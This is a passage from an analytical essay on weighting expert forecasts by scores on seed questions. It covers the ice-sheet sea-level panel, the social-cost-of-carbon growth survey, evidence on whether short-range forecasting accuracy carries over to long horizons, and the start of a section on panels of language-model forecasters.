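In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, mainly because substantive expertise, meaning knowledge of the subject itself, is hard to measure reliably and validly. The calibration score is open to this objection. Forecaster C, for example, scored a respectable 0.24 despite showing almost no knowledge of glaciers. The information score is supposed to correct for this, but it measures only how much an expert claims to know.

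Cooke (2015) replied that Bolger and Rowe had ignored a large amount of public data on how experts perform. They responded with *There is Data, and then there is Data*, arguing in the subtitle that only experimental evidence will determine whether weighting is useful.

Cooke's objection is a good one, since many of the studies were available by then and performance weights had done better in most of them. But experiments could vary how closely the seeds resemble the targets, and so answer a question that reanalyzing old panels cannot. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues say in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that it would be useful to know how much the seeds can differ from the targets before scores on the seeds stop predicting performance.

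Their own study used eight groups to which 58 participants had been randomly assigned. Each group answered the same thirteen questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a particular reef would find. The median calibration score across the groups was 0.36 with equal weights, and no version of performance weights raised it. The median information score rose from 1.14 with equal weights to about 1.6 with most versions of performance weights.

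Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can help but are not guaranteed to. With some versions of the weights, a few groups' best guesses were less accurate than the median individual's. They tested the weights on the same thirteen questions they had used to set them, so the benefit on new questions would probably be smaller. They also had trouble finding questions that monitoring would answer within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the reef closely.

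### Targets that someone later observed

The most direct test would be to wait until the target questions resolve. Cooke says this has been possible in a few studies, but that most targets cannot be observed in time to help with the decision. The Dutch property panel is one of the exceptions, because its targets resolved after a year. The reef questions come close, since they were about future events of the kind that matter in real risk assessments, but Hemming and colleagues used them as seeds.

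In *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues (2014) studied two invasive fish that might establish themselves in Lake Erie, but their validation used held-out seed questions rather than outcomes for those fish. Eleven experts answered fifteen seed questions, mostly about the amounts and diets of other fish in the lake in 2011 (*Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*), and one expert received all the weight.

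Cooke tested these weights on nearly 10,000 splits, with one to six seed questions in the training set and at least nine in the test set. Performance weights had an average combined score 2.2 to 2.9 times that of equal weights, depending on the size of the training set. This is better evidence than most of the results with 80% in training, because nine questions can reveal more overconfidence than two. But it isn't direct evidence about the carp estimates. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Study shows Asian carp could establish in Lake Erie*, there was still no evidence that either species had established itself, so nobody could check the experts' estimates of what would happen if they did.

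Held-out tests therefore support using performance weights for more questions of the same kind, answered by the same experts at about the same time, especially if at least one expert is well calibrated. In the glacier example, the analyst could use them to check whether the weights would improve a forecast for a twenty-first glacier between 1950 and 2020. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that even this success might not carry over to the targets if the differences between experts came from something particular to the seed questions. A target in 2100 also has a much longer horizon than any of the seeds, and no way of splitting the seeds can test whether that matters.

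## How two policy estimates used seed scores: ice sheets and economic growth

Two studies have used seed scores to weight human experts' forecasts for dates as distant as 2300. In one, experts estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, and researchers have since repeated that study with language models. In the other, experts estimated how fast rich economies will grow. Coastal planners and US regulators relied on such estimates, so it matters how much the weights changed them.

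### The ice-sheet panel

*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) describes two workshops held in early 2018, one in Washington with thirteen glaciologists and one near London with nine. Computer models of ice sheets were still unreliable, and satellites had observed the ice for only about 25 years, too short a time to separate a lasting trend from natural variation.

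The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for snowfall, surface runoff and the flow of ice into the sea. They did this for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The questions assumed that global temperature would level off in 2100 at either 2°C or 5°C above its preindustrial level, so the experts did not have to predict the warming.

The experts also answered sixteen seed questions about glaciology. Their briefing note included a sample seed question from an earlier study: how much mass per square meter had Iceland's nine main ice caps gained or lost in 2009/2010?

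Two experts had misunderstood the target questions, so the analysts scored the other twenty. Calibration scores ranged from about one in 70 million to 0.52. Eight experts scored above the cut-off of 0.01 and shared all the weight. Bamber and colleagues chose this cut-off partly to keep experts from both workshops, and it left six from Washington and two from London. A cut-off of 0.05 would have removed two of the eight, apparently including one from London. The cut-off that maximized the combination's score would have kept only two experts.

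With 2°C of warming, the combined forecast for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 had quantiles of 3, 26 and 81 cm. With 5°C, they were 7, 51 and 178 cm. These figures include about 8 cm that the ice sheets would add if they kept losing ice at their 2000–2010 rate.

### What equal weights would have changed

In their supplement, Bamber and colleagues compare performance weights with equal weights for the same eight experts. The table gives the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for 5°C of warming, without the 2000–2010 rate.

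| Year | Performance weights (cm) | Equal weights (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | −3, 8, 34 | −2, 7, 41 |
| 2100 | −1, 43, 170 | −1, 46, 179 |
| 2200 | −10, 115, 735 | −6, 129, 844 |
| 2300 | −9, 202, 966 | −3, 214, 1,070 |

For 2100, equal weights raise the median by 3 cm and the 95% quantile by 9 cm. With 2°C of warming, equal weights change the estimates less, from −5, 18 and 73 cm to −5, 17 and 75 cm. By 2200 the upper ends differ by about a meter, but both are so high that a planner might well treat them the same way.

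This comparison understates the effect of the seeds because its equal-weight baseline includes only the experts who passed the seed test and leaves out the other twelve. A pilot study described in the briefing note included all nine of its experts in the baseline. With 3°C of warming by 2100, equal weights gave quantiles of 24, 58 and 112 cm. The best-scoring combination, which used only two of the nine experts, gave 7, 31 and 72 cm, so performance weighting nearly halved the median.

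The seeds were less useful for choosing between the best experts. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, reanalyzed the panel's forecasts for 5°C of warming. The two glaciologists with the most weight, 30% and 28%, expected average contributions to sea level of 43 and 79 cm by 2100. Both were well calibrated on the seeds, but their scores of 0.40 and 0.52 were too close to show whose forecast for 2100 to believe.

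The total also depends on whether high values occur together. The experts therefore judged, for example, how likely Greenland's runoff was to exceed their 95% quantile if its flow of ice into the sea exceeded theirs for that process. In Kurowicka and colleagues' analysis, including these judgments raised the 95% quantile of the performance-weighted total from 148 to 165 cm and the probability of more than two meters from 1% to 4.8%. The 17 cm increase is larger than the 9 cm change from switching to equal weights, although switching adds 24 cm if the processes are treated as independent. The seeds did not test these judgments of dependence, which may require a different skill.

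A good seed score also doesn't guarantee that an expert understood the target question. During the London workshop, the analysts realized the question about ice flowing into the sea was ambiguous. Ice that rests on the seabed already displaces water, so only part of it raises sea level when it is lost. Four of the 22 experts, including one with a high score and a large weight, had counted all of it. The analysts used an ice-sheet model to correct that expert's Antarctic figures. An analyst with an AI panel should check for similar misreadings, which forecasters built on the same model may share.

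### How the forecast entered sea-level assessments

Bamber and colleagues added projections for mountain glaciers, warming seawater and water stored on land. The resulting quantiles for total sea-level rise between 2000 and 2100 were 36, 69 and 126 cm with 2°C of warming, and 62, 111 and 238 cm with 5°C. They concluded that planners should consider scenarios above two meters.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports many governments use for planning, was more cautious and left the expert panel out of the main projections in its 2021 assessment. Those projections gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100 under very high emissions. The IPCC used the panel's estimates, together with a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse, for a separate set of projections labeled "low confidence." Based on these, it said a rise approaching two meters by 2100 could not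 be ruled out.

Other projections from 2021 were lower. *Projected land ice contributions to twenty-first-century sea level rise* combined results from many computer models and gave a median of 25 cm from all land ice by 2100 under the emissions pledges of the time. Mountain glaciers contributed half of that, leaving about 12 cm for the ice sheets. The expert panel's median was 26 cm, and it assumed only 2°C of warming, which is less than the pledges implied. The starting years differ slightly, but not by enough to explain the gap. The experts may have been allowing for processes that the models leave out, so the gap doesn't show that they were wrong.

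Observations cannot yet settle the matter, because the first date the glaciologists forecast is 2050. In *Ice sheet and climate processes driving the uncertainty in projections*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues give total sea-level rise for each decade. For 2020, on the warmer path, the median is 9 cm above the level in 2000, with a 90% range of 7 to 12 cm. Satellites measured a rise of about 7 cm, at the bottom of that range. But the 2020 figure comes from interpolation and from the other causes of sea-level rise.

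### The economic growth survey

The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used it to decide whether a climate regulation is worth its cost. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the calculation needs economic projections that span centuries. In 2017, the US National Academies recommended producing these projections by combining statistical methods with structured expert judgment. The research institute Resources for the Future did so, and *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) presents the results.

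Ten economists took part in the growth survey in 2019 and 2020. They included Robert Gordon, known for arguing that American growth will stay slow, and Erik Brynjolfsson, who expects more from digital technology. Each gave quantiles for income per person in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The appendix by Rennert and colleagues lists all eleven seeds:

- the average annual growth of China, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2017, and how much each varied from year to year (six questions);
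- the average error of the Congressional Budget Office's five-year forecasts of US growth (one question);
- the cost of starting a business and the time needed to enforce a contract in 2018, in poor countries and in rich ones (four questions).

All of these seed questions are retrodictions, and the six about growth are not about the OECD. Several would probably count as adjacent retrodictions, the weakest type in Cooke and Goossens's ranking. The economists had to answer the seed questions without consulting sources, but could consult sources for the target questions. An analyst could not reuse these seed questions for an AI panel, because all the answers come from published statistics.

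One economist declined to answer the seed questions. Of the other nine, six had calibration scores above 0.05, and their weights ranged from 3% to 30%. The best-scoring cut-off would have given one economist all the weight. Rennert and colleagues rejected it because the result would have changed greatly if that person had left the panel.

According to a footnote, the survey used item weights, so an economist who was confident about 2300 gained influence over the forecast for that year, even though no seed question tested confidence that far ahead.

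The economists' calibration scores may also not have reflected lasting differences between them. Rennert and colleagues scrambled the answers 1,000 times, as in the test of the random expert hypothesis. The real panel had an average calibration score of 0.23, and 86% of the scrambled panels did better. The best score and the spread of scores were also unremarkable. According to the paper's text, no scrambled panel had an expert as badly calibrated as the worst real one, but in the table only 91% of scrambled panels lacked such an expert, short of the 95% that Rennert and colleagues treat as significant.

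The economists differed consistently in how narrow their ranges were. Rennert and colleagues conclude that chance does not explain the differences in performance. That seems right for the width of the ranges but not for calibration, which largely determines the weights.

### From growth to the cost of carbon

On the seed questions, the performance-weighted forecasts scored 0.49 for calibration and 0.46 for information, compared with 0.37 and 0.27 for the equally weighted forecasts. The lower information score means that the equally weighted ranges were roughly a quarter wider. Rennert and colleagues plot the growth forecasts under both sets of weights, but their appendix gives no carbon cost for equal weights, though a rough calculation can suggest how much the cost would change.

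Economic growth affects the carbon cost in two opposite ways. If climate damage takes a fixed share of income, the damage is larger when people are richer. But an extra dollar matters less to richer people, so the calculation discounts their losses more heavily. In the version with a near-term discount rate of 2%, the discount rate is 0.2% plus 1.24 times the growth rate of income per person. An extra half a percentage point of annual growth for a century would make the damage at the end of it 1.65 times larger, but the extra discounting would divide its present value by 1.86, for a net fall of about 11%.

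If equal weights left median growth unchanged and made the range a quarter wider, the present value of damage would rise by about 2% for damage a century away and 7% for damage two centuries away, because slow-growth futures, which the calculation discounts least, would become more likely. The team's best-known estimate, published in *Nature* in 2022, was $185 a ton, so equal weights might add between $4 and $13. This ignores the effect of growth on emissions, and any shift in median growth could matter more than the wider range. The discount rate matters far more than either, since the team's estimate was $80 with a near-term rate of 3%.

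The growth forecast was extremely wide, with 1% and 99% quantiles of −0.6% and 4.4% for average annual growth through 2300. Over 280 years, the lower rate would reduce income per person to about a fifth of its starting level, and the higher rate would multiply it by about 170,000. Rennert and colleagues note that no country in their historical data has kept up growth above 3% for even a century.

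The Environmental Protection Agency used the team's projections of population, growth and emissions in an analysis issued with its December 2023 rule on methane from oil and gas operations. Its central estimate was $190 a ton, compared with the $51 the government had been using. In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group responsible for the government-wide estimates and told the agency to consider dropping the calculation. That May, the White House told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law required it.

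Trump's order called the calculation politicized and poorly grounded in science, but did not mention the experts or their weights. Cooke's rational consensus could not bind the new administration because it had not agreed to the procedure in advance.

### Carrying the weights across decades

Both teams had the answers to their seed questions almost at once. Bamber and colleagues must have had theirs by the second day of each workshop, because they showed the glaciologists preliminary performance-weighted results that day.

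| Panel | Period covered by the seeds | Wait for the answers | Horizon of the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets | One year, in the sample seed | None | 32 to 282 years |
| Economic growth | Up to 38 years in the past | None | 30 to 280 years |

To justify using the weights for such distant targets, both teams point to the Classical Model's results on held-out seeds, but neither offers evidence that the differences between experts last for decades. (Some evidence exists for horizons of up to about 25 years.)

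Bamber and colleagues also compare their method to weighting climate models by how well they reproduce twentieth-century temperatures. The comparison is only partly convincing. A climate model uses the same equations for the past century and the next, so its record tests at least some of the physics behind its forecast. A glaciologist who gives good ranges for particular measurements has shown that they can judge their own uncertainty, but they may not have a sound theory of how ice sheets behave over a century.

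*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* makes the related objection that analysts may struggle to test experts against known data when the target involves "never-before-observed phenomena driven by poorly understood processes." For example, seven of the 22 glaciologists thought West Antarctica's recent ice loss was mostly natural variation, seven put more weight on outside causes such as warming, and eight gave the two equal weight. The answer matters a great deal for 2100, but, as with the Thwaites seed, a single year's measurements would do little to show who is right.

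Seed scores still have a practical benefit. A 2016 post in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, credits the Classical Model with easing scientists' suspicion of an earlier ice-sheet study. That is a fair reason to prefer a tested panel to an untested one, but it may also lead people to trust the forecast for 2300 more than the seed scores justify.

The growth survey has the same problem with AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), experts expected annual GDP growth of around 4% if AI systems surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks. They disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Testing whether they know how fast China grew after 1980, or how long it takes to enforce a contract, would do little to show which of them is right.

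## Checking whether accuracy on near questions carries over to distant ones

Weighting a forecast for 2100 by seed scores assumes that the forecaster's errors on the seeds and on the target come from the same process. Once a question resolves, we can see where the answer fell in the forecaster's distribution, such as at the 30th or 97th percentile. The seeds provide a sample of these percentiles, and the weighting assumes that the target's percentile will be drawn from the same distribution as theirs. If so, a forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the answers to 90% of such seeds will also have a 90% chance of giving a range for 2100 that contains the answer.

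Performance weights can be useful even if every forecaster gets worse at longer horizons, as long as the better ones stay better. The weights will still favor the right forecasters, although the combined range will be too narrow. An analyst therefore needs to know both whether forecasters stay calibrated over long horizons and whether their ranking stays the same.

### How the assumption can fail

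A forecaster may do well on the seed questions because of conditions that later end. For example, a rule of thumb about how fast a glacier flows may work only while floating ice in front of the glacier holds it back. If such conditions have a 2% chance of ending each year, the chance that they still hold after 30 years is 0.98³⁰, or 55%. For a forecast made in 2026, the chance that they last until the target date is 50% for 2060 and 22% for 2100.

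In the ice-sheet example, performance weights gave a 7% probability that the ice sheets will add more than a meter to sea level by 2100, and equal weights would give 25%. If the seed scores become worthless once the conditions end, the analyst could weight the 7% by 0.22 and the 25% by 0.78, which gives 21%. The result would be 13% if the conditions had only a 0.5% chance of ending each year, and 25% if they had a 5% chance.

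The seeds provide little evidence about which of these rates is right. Conditions with a 0.5% or 5% chance of ending each year would last through a one-year seed question 99.5% or 95% of the time, respectively, so both would usually look stable. The twenty glacier seeds cover a longer period, but it is the same seventy years for all of them, so they are not independent tests of how long conditions last.

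Accuracy can also fail to carry over when nothing about the world changes. Suppose a glacier's annual ice loss varies with the weather, with a standard deviation of 10 units, and a forecaster's estimate of the trend in annual loss is typically off by 1 unit per year. If the forecaster allows for the weather but treats the trend as certain, its 90% ranges for annual loss will contain the truth 90% of the time after one year but only 40% of the time after thirty, when the trend error accounts for nine-tenths of the variance. A second forecaster that allowed correctly for both the weather and the trend error would give almost the same ranges for next year, so no reasonable number of one-year seed questions would separate the two.

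The assumption that accuracy on near questions carries over to distant ones is safest for quantities that keep fluctuating around a stable average. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six statistical models on ten economic variables from many countries. For variables that plausibly behave this way, even a simple model that predicts each year's value from the previous year's seemed reasonably well calibrated at horizons of 10 and 25 years. Sea level and the capability of AI systems do not fluctuate around a stable average.

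### Records over months and a few years

Forecasting skill persists over short periods. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared people's accuracy in pairs of tournament seasons and found an average correlation of 0.70. The measure multiplies each person's score by the share of questions they answered, so part of this correlation may come from differences in participation. Past accuracy had a correlation of only 0.13 with the accuracy of single forecasts, largely because luck affects every outcome. A government deciding on a sea wall may depend on one or two forecasts, too few for luck to average out as it can over a season.

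Tetlock's superforecasters kept their advantage over ordinary forecasters at horizons of at least a year. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, includes unpublished results from the Good Judgment Project in its notes. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at judging which outcome was more likely. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and about as well as they did at 125 days. The project had selected superforecasters for their scores, so this is evidence that selection by score works at somewhat longer horizons than the one to six months that most of the project's questions took to resolve.

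An older study by Tetlock is less encouraging. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked experts about countries inside and outside their own fields and measured how well they distinguished outcomes that happened from those that did not. According to Open Philanthropy, experts scored 0.027 inside their fields and 0.023 outside them on forecasts one or two years ahead, where higher is better. On longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead, both scores were 0.021, so the experts' small advantage in their own fields had disappeared.

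Public forecasting sites have some longer records. The research organization Rethink Priorities analyzed 47,548 predictions by users of PredictionBook, a site for hobbyists. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.162 for predictions that resolved within a year and 0.140 for those that took more than five years. The long-range predictions probably scored better because the questions were different. Perfectly calibrated forecasters who gave the same probabilities would have scored 0.138 and 0.118, so the long-range questions apparently allowed more confident answers. The part of the score that came from poor calibration was nearly the same for both groups.

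The pattern of errors did change, because over longer horizons events happened less often than people had predicted. Practiced users made this mistake too. Rethink Priorities fitted a correction to part of the data from the more active users. It lowers a 60% forecast to 55% if the question resolves within a year, and to 41% if it takes more than five years. Rethink Priorities warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, and the difference between the questions may again explain the gap. But an analyst who corrected a long-range forecast using errors on short-range questions would have corrected it too little.

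### Old forecasts of the distant future

People have published forecasts for decades ahead since at least the 1960s. Muehlhauser tried to learn from how they turned out but found little that was useful. Many were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it did not define "reliable". Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they were overconfident, and there was usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with.

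*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) summarizes the few studies that did count successes. Fye and colleagues (2013) found that 38 to 39% of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead came true, compared with 14% of those for longer periods. They counted a forecast as correct if its date was off by at most 30% of the horizon. A twenty-year forecast could be six years early or late, and a five-year forecast only a year and a half, so the long-range forecasts did worse despite an easier test.

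The subject of the forecast may matter as much as the horizon. Albright (2002) checked forecasts from 1967 for the year 2000 and judged about 80% of those on computers and communication correct, but less than about half of those in every other field. In a study of mental health care, 13 of 18 predictions from 1981 were right thirty years later. Someone flipping a coin would do that well about 5% of the time.

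Kott and Perconti collected 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Their five sources included a think-tank report and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements, and the overall accuracy was high. However, Kott and Perconti had rewritten statements with qualifiers like "it is possible, if research succeeds" as plain predictions, which removed the original writers' uncertainty. They also counted a technology as available if any country had built and tested a working system, even if no army was using it.

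Muehlhauser's employer paid for another study of more than 400 old forecasts, but the study's scoring rule produced some strange results. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that stations for communicating with spacecraft would have in 1985. The study scored it as thirteen years off because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

These studies show how often old forecasts came true, but even a flawless version of them would not test performance weights. That would also require each forecaster's record on short-range questions from the same period, so that we could check whether seed scores predict long-range accuracy.

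AI systems have almost no long-range forecasting record. One exception is talkie, a language model trained only on text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* reports how improbable short descriptions of later historical events were according to the model. The descriptions became more improbable after 1930, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then the improbability leveled off. This may mean that the model already had little ability to predict events that far ahead, or the measure may partly reflect unfamiliar words. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, when asked about 2026, described steamships that cross from London to New York in ten days.

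### Specialists and non-specialists over 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the best long-range test with stated probabilities. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988, and 34 did in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power, and back the declaration with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The last forecasts became resolvable in 2022.

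The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column shows the score from forecasting the same probability every time, equal to the rate at which such changes happened over that period. Nobody could have known that rate in advance.

| Topic and horizon | Changes that happened | Specialists | Non-specialists | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 1 of 42 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
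| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 4 of 42 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 5 of 42 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 4 of 40 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 5 of 40 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 9 of 40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Averaged over the three horizons, specialists in nuclear proliferation scored 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. In the 25-year forecasts, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to cases in which a country became a declared nuclear power and 9% to cases in which it did not. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, so expertise made no real difference.

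Tetlock and colleagues compare specialists with non-specialists, which tests the credentials that seed questions were supposed to replace. In 1988, the specialists were the four people who said that much of their career had involved nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. In 1997, people counted as specialists if they had written articles or similar work on the topic. Nobody scored the forecasters on seed questions first, and Tetlock and colleagues do not compare people who had good five-year scores with people who had bad ones.

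The study still comes closer than any other to showing whether a short-range advantage lasts, because we can treat the five-year forecasts as seeds. On nuclear weapons, the specialists were slightly ahead at five years and still ahead at 25. On borders, they had no advantage early or later, and everyone's accuracy fell faster than on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that the Brier score rose by 0.005 a year on borders and 0.002 on nuclear weapons.

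Borders changed more often, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference. Between 5 and 25 years, the score from stating the actual frequency got worse by 0.08 on both topics, while the specialists' score got worse by 0.03 on nuclear weapons and 0.09 on borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political scientists have fewer lasting principles to apply to secession. If they are right, seed scores should carry over best where the forecaster's advantage comes from knowing something that will remain true.

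Two topics are too few to establish this as a general rule, though they suggest it. The evidence on nuclear weapons is also thinner than the "25-year" label implies. The five changes come from only three events, some counted more than once: India's and Pakistan's tests in 1998, and North Korea's in 2006. Because the forecasts are cumulative, Pakistan's tests count toward the 1997 group's 25-year score even though they came only a year later. Only one of the five changes happened more than ten years after the forecast. It was North Korea's test, measured from 1988, when only four specialists took part. The specialists deserve credit for the countries they correctly dismissed, but the study contains very little evidence that they could foresee a distant change.

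Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. People spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of answers were zero. The forecasts could also be scored against only one course of history. When they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons after 2008, the specialists' lead grew slightly.

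In 1997, the proliferation specialists gave a 5% probability to the use of nuclear weapons in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average log score of 3.21 against the others' 2.63 (lower is better). Forecasters who dismiss a danger can therefore have better short-range scores until the year it occurs.

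In the same study, the most accurate way to combine forecasts from a large enough group at 5 and 10 years was a method designed to use what different forecasters know. At 25 years, a simple average was slightly better. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialized knowledge still distinguishes forecasters over ten years, but that most of their disagreement about the more distant future may be noise. If so, weighting forecasters by past performance may also help less on distant questions, although the study did not test this.

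Tetlock and colleagues projected the trend in accuracy out to 50 and 100 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation would still do better after a century than someone who always says 50%, while forecasts about borders would become no better than that just after 50 years. Always saying 50% is easy to beat when events are rare. Someone who always said 23% about the borders would have scored 0.17 over 25 years, against 0.25 for always saying 50% (lower is better). The projection also assumes that the world keeps changing at a similar rate, and Tetlock and colleagues note that the most accurate forecasters may be the most vulnerable if it does not. These forecasters came closest to treating risk as constant from year to year. That assumption works well in a quiet period, so it may help forecasters win short tournaments but make them less accurate over longer ones.

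### The existential risk tournament

A more recent project aimed to connect short-range accuracy with forecasts for 2100. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in September 2025, covers forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

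The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these 38 questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. None of the correlations was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently expect higher or lower risks than the least accurate quarter.

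This result compares forecasters' short-range accuracy with their beliefs about 2100, and nobody knows yet whose beliefs are right, so it doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions. Suppose three forecasters who are accurate on short-range questions put a risk at 4, 5 and 6%, and three inaccurate ones put it at 1, 5 and 9%. Accuracy is uncorrelated with the size of the forecast, since both groups average 5%. If the best estimate anyone could make is 5%, the accurate forecasters are much closer to it on average, but if it is 9%, one of the inaccurate forecasters is closest.

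The result suggests that weighting by short-range scores would not have changed the combined forecast much. The same is true of the nuclear war forecasts from 1997, in which specialists and non-specialists disagreed about the next ten years but gave probabilities of 40% and 42% for the next hundred. Seed scores matter most to a decision when good and bad scorers disagree about the target question.

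The questions about AI show how a good record can stop being useful. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and the subject experts had given it 8.6%. Three other questions concerned scores on standard tests of AI systems:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
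|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The Olympiad result alone favors the experts by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. Rapid progress in language models caused all four outcomes, so they are closer to one independent observation than to four, and it would be a mistake to multiply their ratios to get a factor of about 65.

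Superforecasters were selected largely for their accuracy on questions about world events that resolved within months. On such questions, expecting little change is usually right. This habit plausibly made their AI forecasts less accurate once AI began to improve much faster than before. The tournament results don't prove this, because the superforecasters may simply have known less about AI, although the experts knew more and were also surprised.

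On climate technology, the superforecasters came closer than the experts. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year was 0.60 million tons and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. An analyst who used these climate questions as seeds would have given more weight to the superforecasters, whereas the AI questions would have favored the experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

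A habit of giving low probabilities to dramatic events would also have worked well for bioterrorism. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a project in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the probability that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The upper ends of their estimates added up to 5.4 expected attacks, but there was apparently only one. If attacks happen independently and 5.4 was the right expectation, the chance of one or fewer was about 3%. The paper treats this as slight evidence for preferring superforecasters to experts on catastrophic risks over the next century. That may be right for biology, but the AI questions favor the experts.

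Individual participants in the tournament also failed to beat two very simple methods, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions involved unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. A forecaster can score well on seed questions like these without knowing what might break the trend. An analyst should therefore include both simple methods on any panel, and be wary of giving a forecaster a large weight for 2100 if it does no better than they do on the seed questions.

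### Scoring the same forecasters twice

We would most like to see a study that gives each person in a large group one score on short-range questions and another on questions that took decades to resolve. No such study seems to exist. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, proposed testing whether calibration on short- and medium-range forecasts is correlated with calibration on long-range ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still calls extending track-record weights to long-horizon questions "an open problem." It recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, which would produce more short-range scores but not the missing long-range ones.

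The 1997 forecasts could provide a small test now. Four of the border changes happened within five years of the forecast, and another four happened after more than ten years. A researcher could score each of the 34 people on the first period, then subtract their 10-year probabilities from their 25-year ones and score the differences on the later period. The subtraction would keep early events from counting twice. But with only four changes in each period, luck would strongly affect both scores, so a weak correlation would be hard to interpret.

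The existential risk tournament will provide a larger test when its next questions resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare participants' accuracy on the questions that have already resolved with their accuracy over five to eight years. If the same people do well on both, that will be the first good evidence that scores from an open tournament predict accuracy beyond a few years. The sea-level target is 74 years away, so an analyst would still have to assume the relationship holds for about nine times as long as anyone has observed it.

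## Running the method with a panel of language models

The forecasters in the existential risk tournament will be the same people when its next questions resolve in 2030, but most AI forecasters available in December 2026 will be out of use by then. Before weighting AI forecasters, an analyst has to decide what a seed score applies to and how long it stays valid.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, define a forecaster as everything that turns a question into a probability, including the language model, the prompt, the search for evidence and the random variation between runs. Changing any of these can change the score. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus entered 65 of its own forecasting programs (bots), which shared a prompt and differed mainly in the language model. The bot using GPT-5.1 beat the average of the others by 11.3 points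 per question when set to reason at length, but by only 4.6 on the standard setting. Metaculus compared eight such pairs, and the bot set to reason longer scored higher in all of them.

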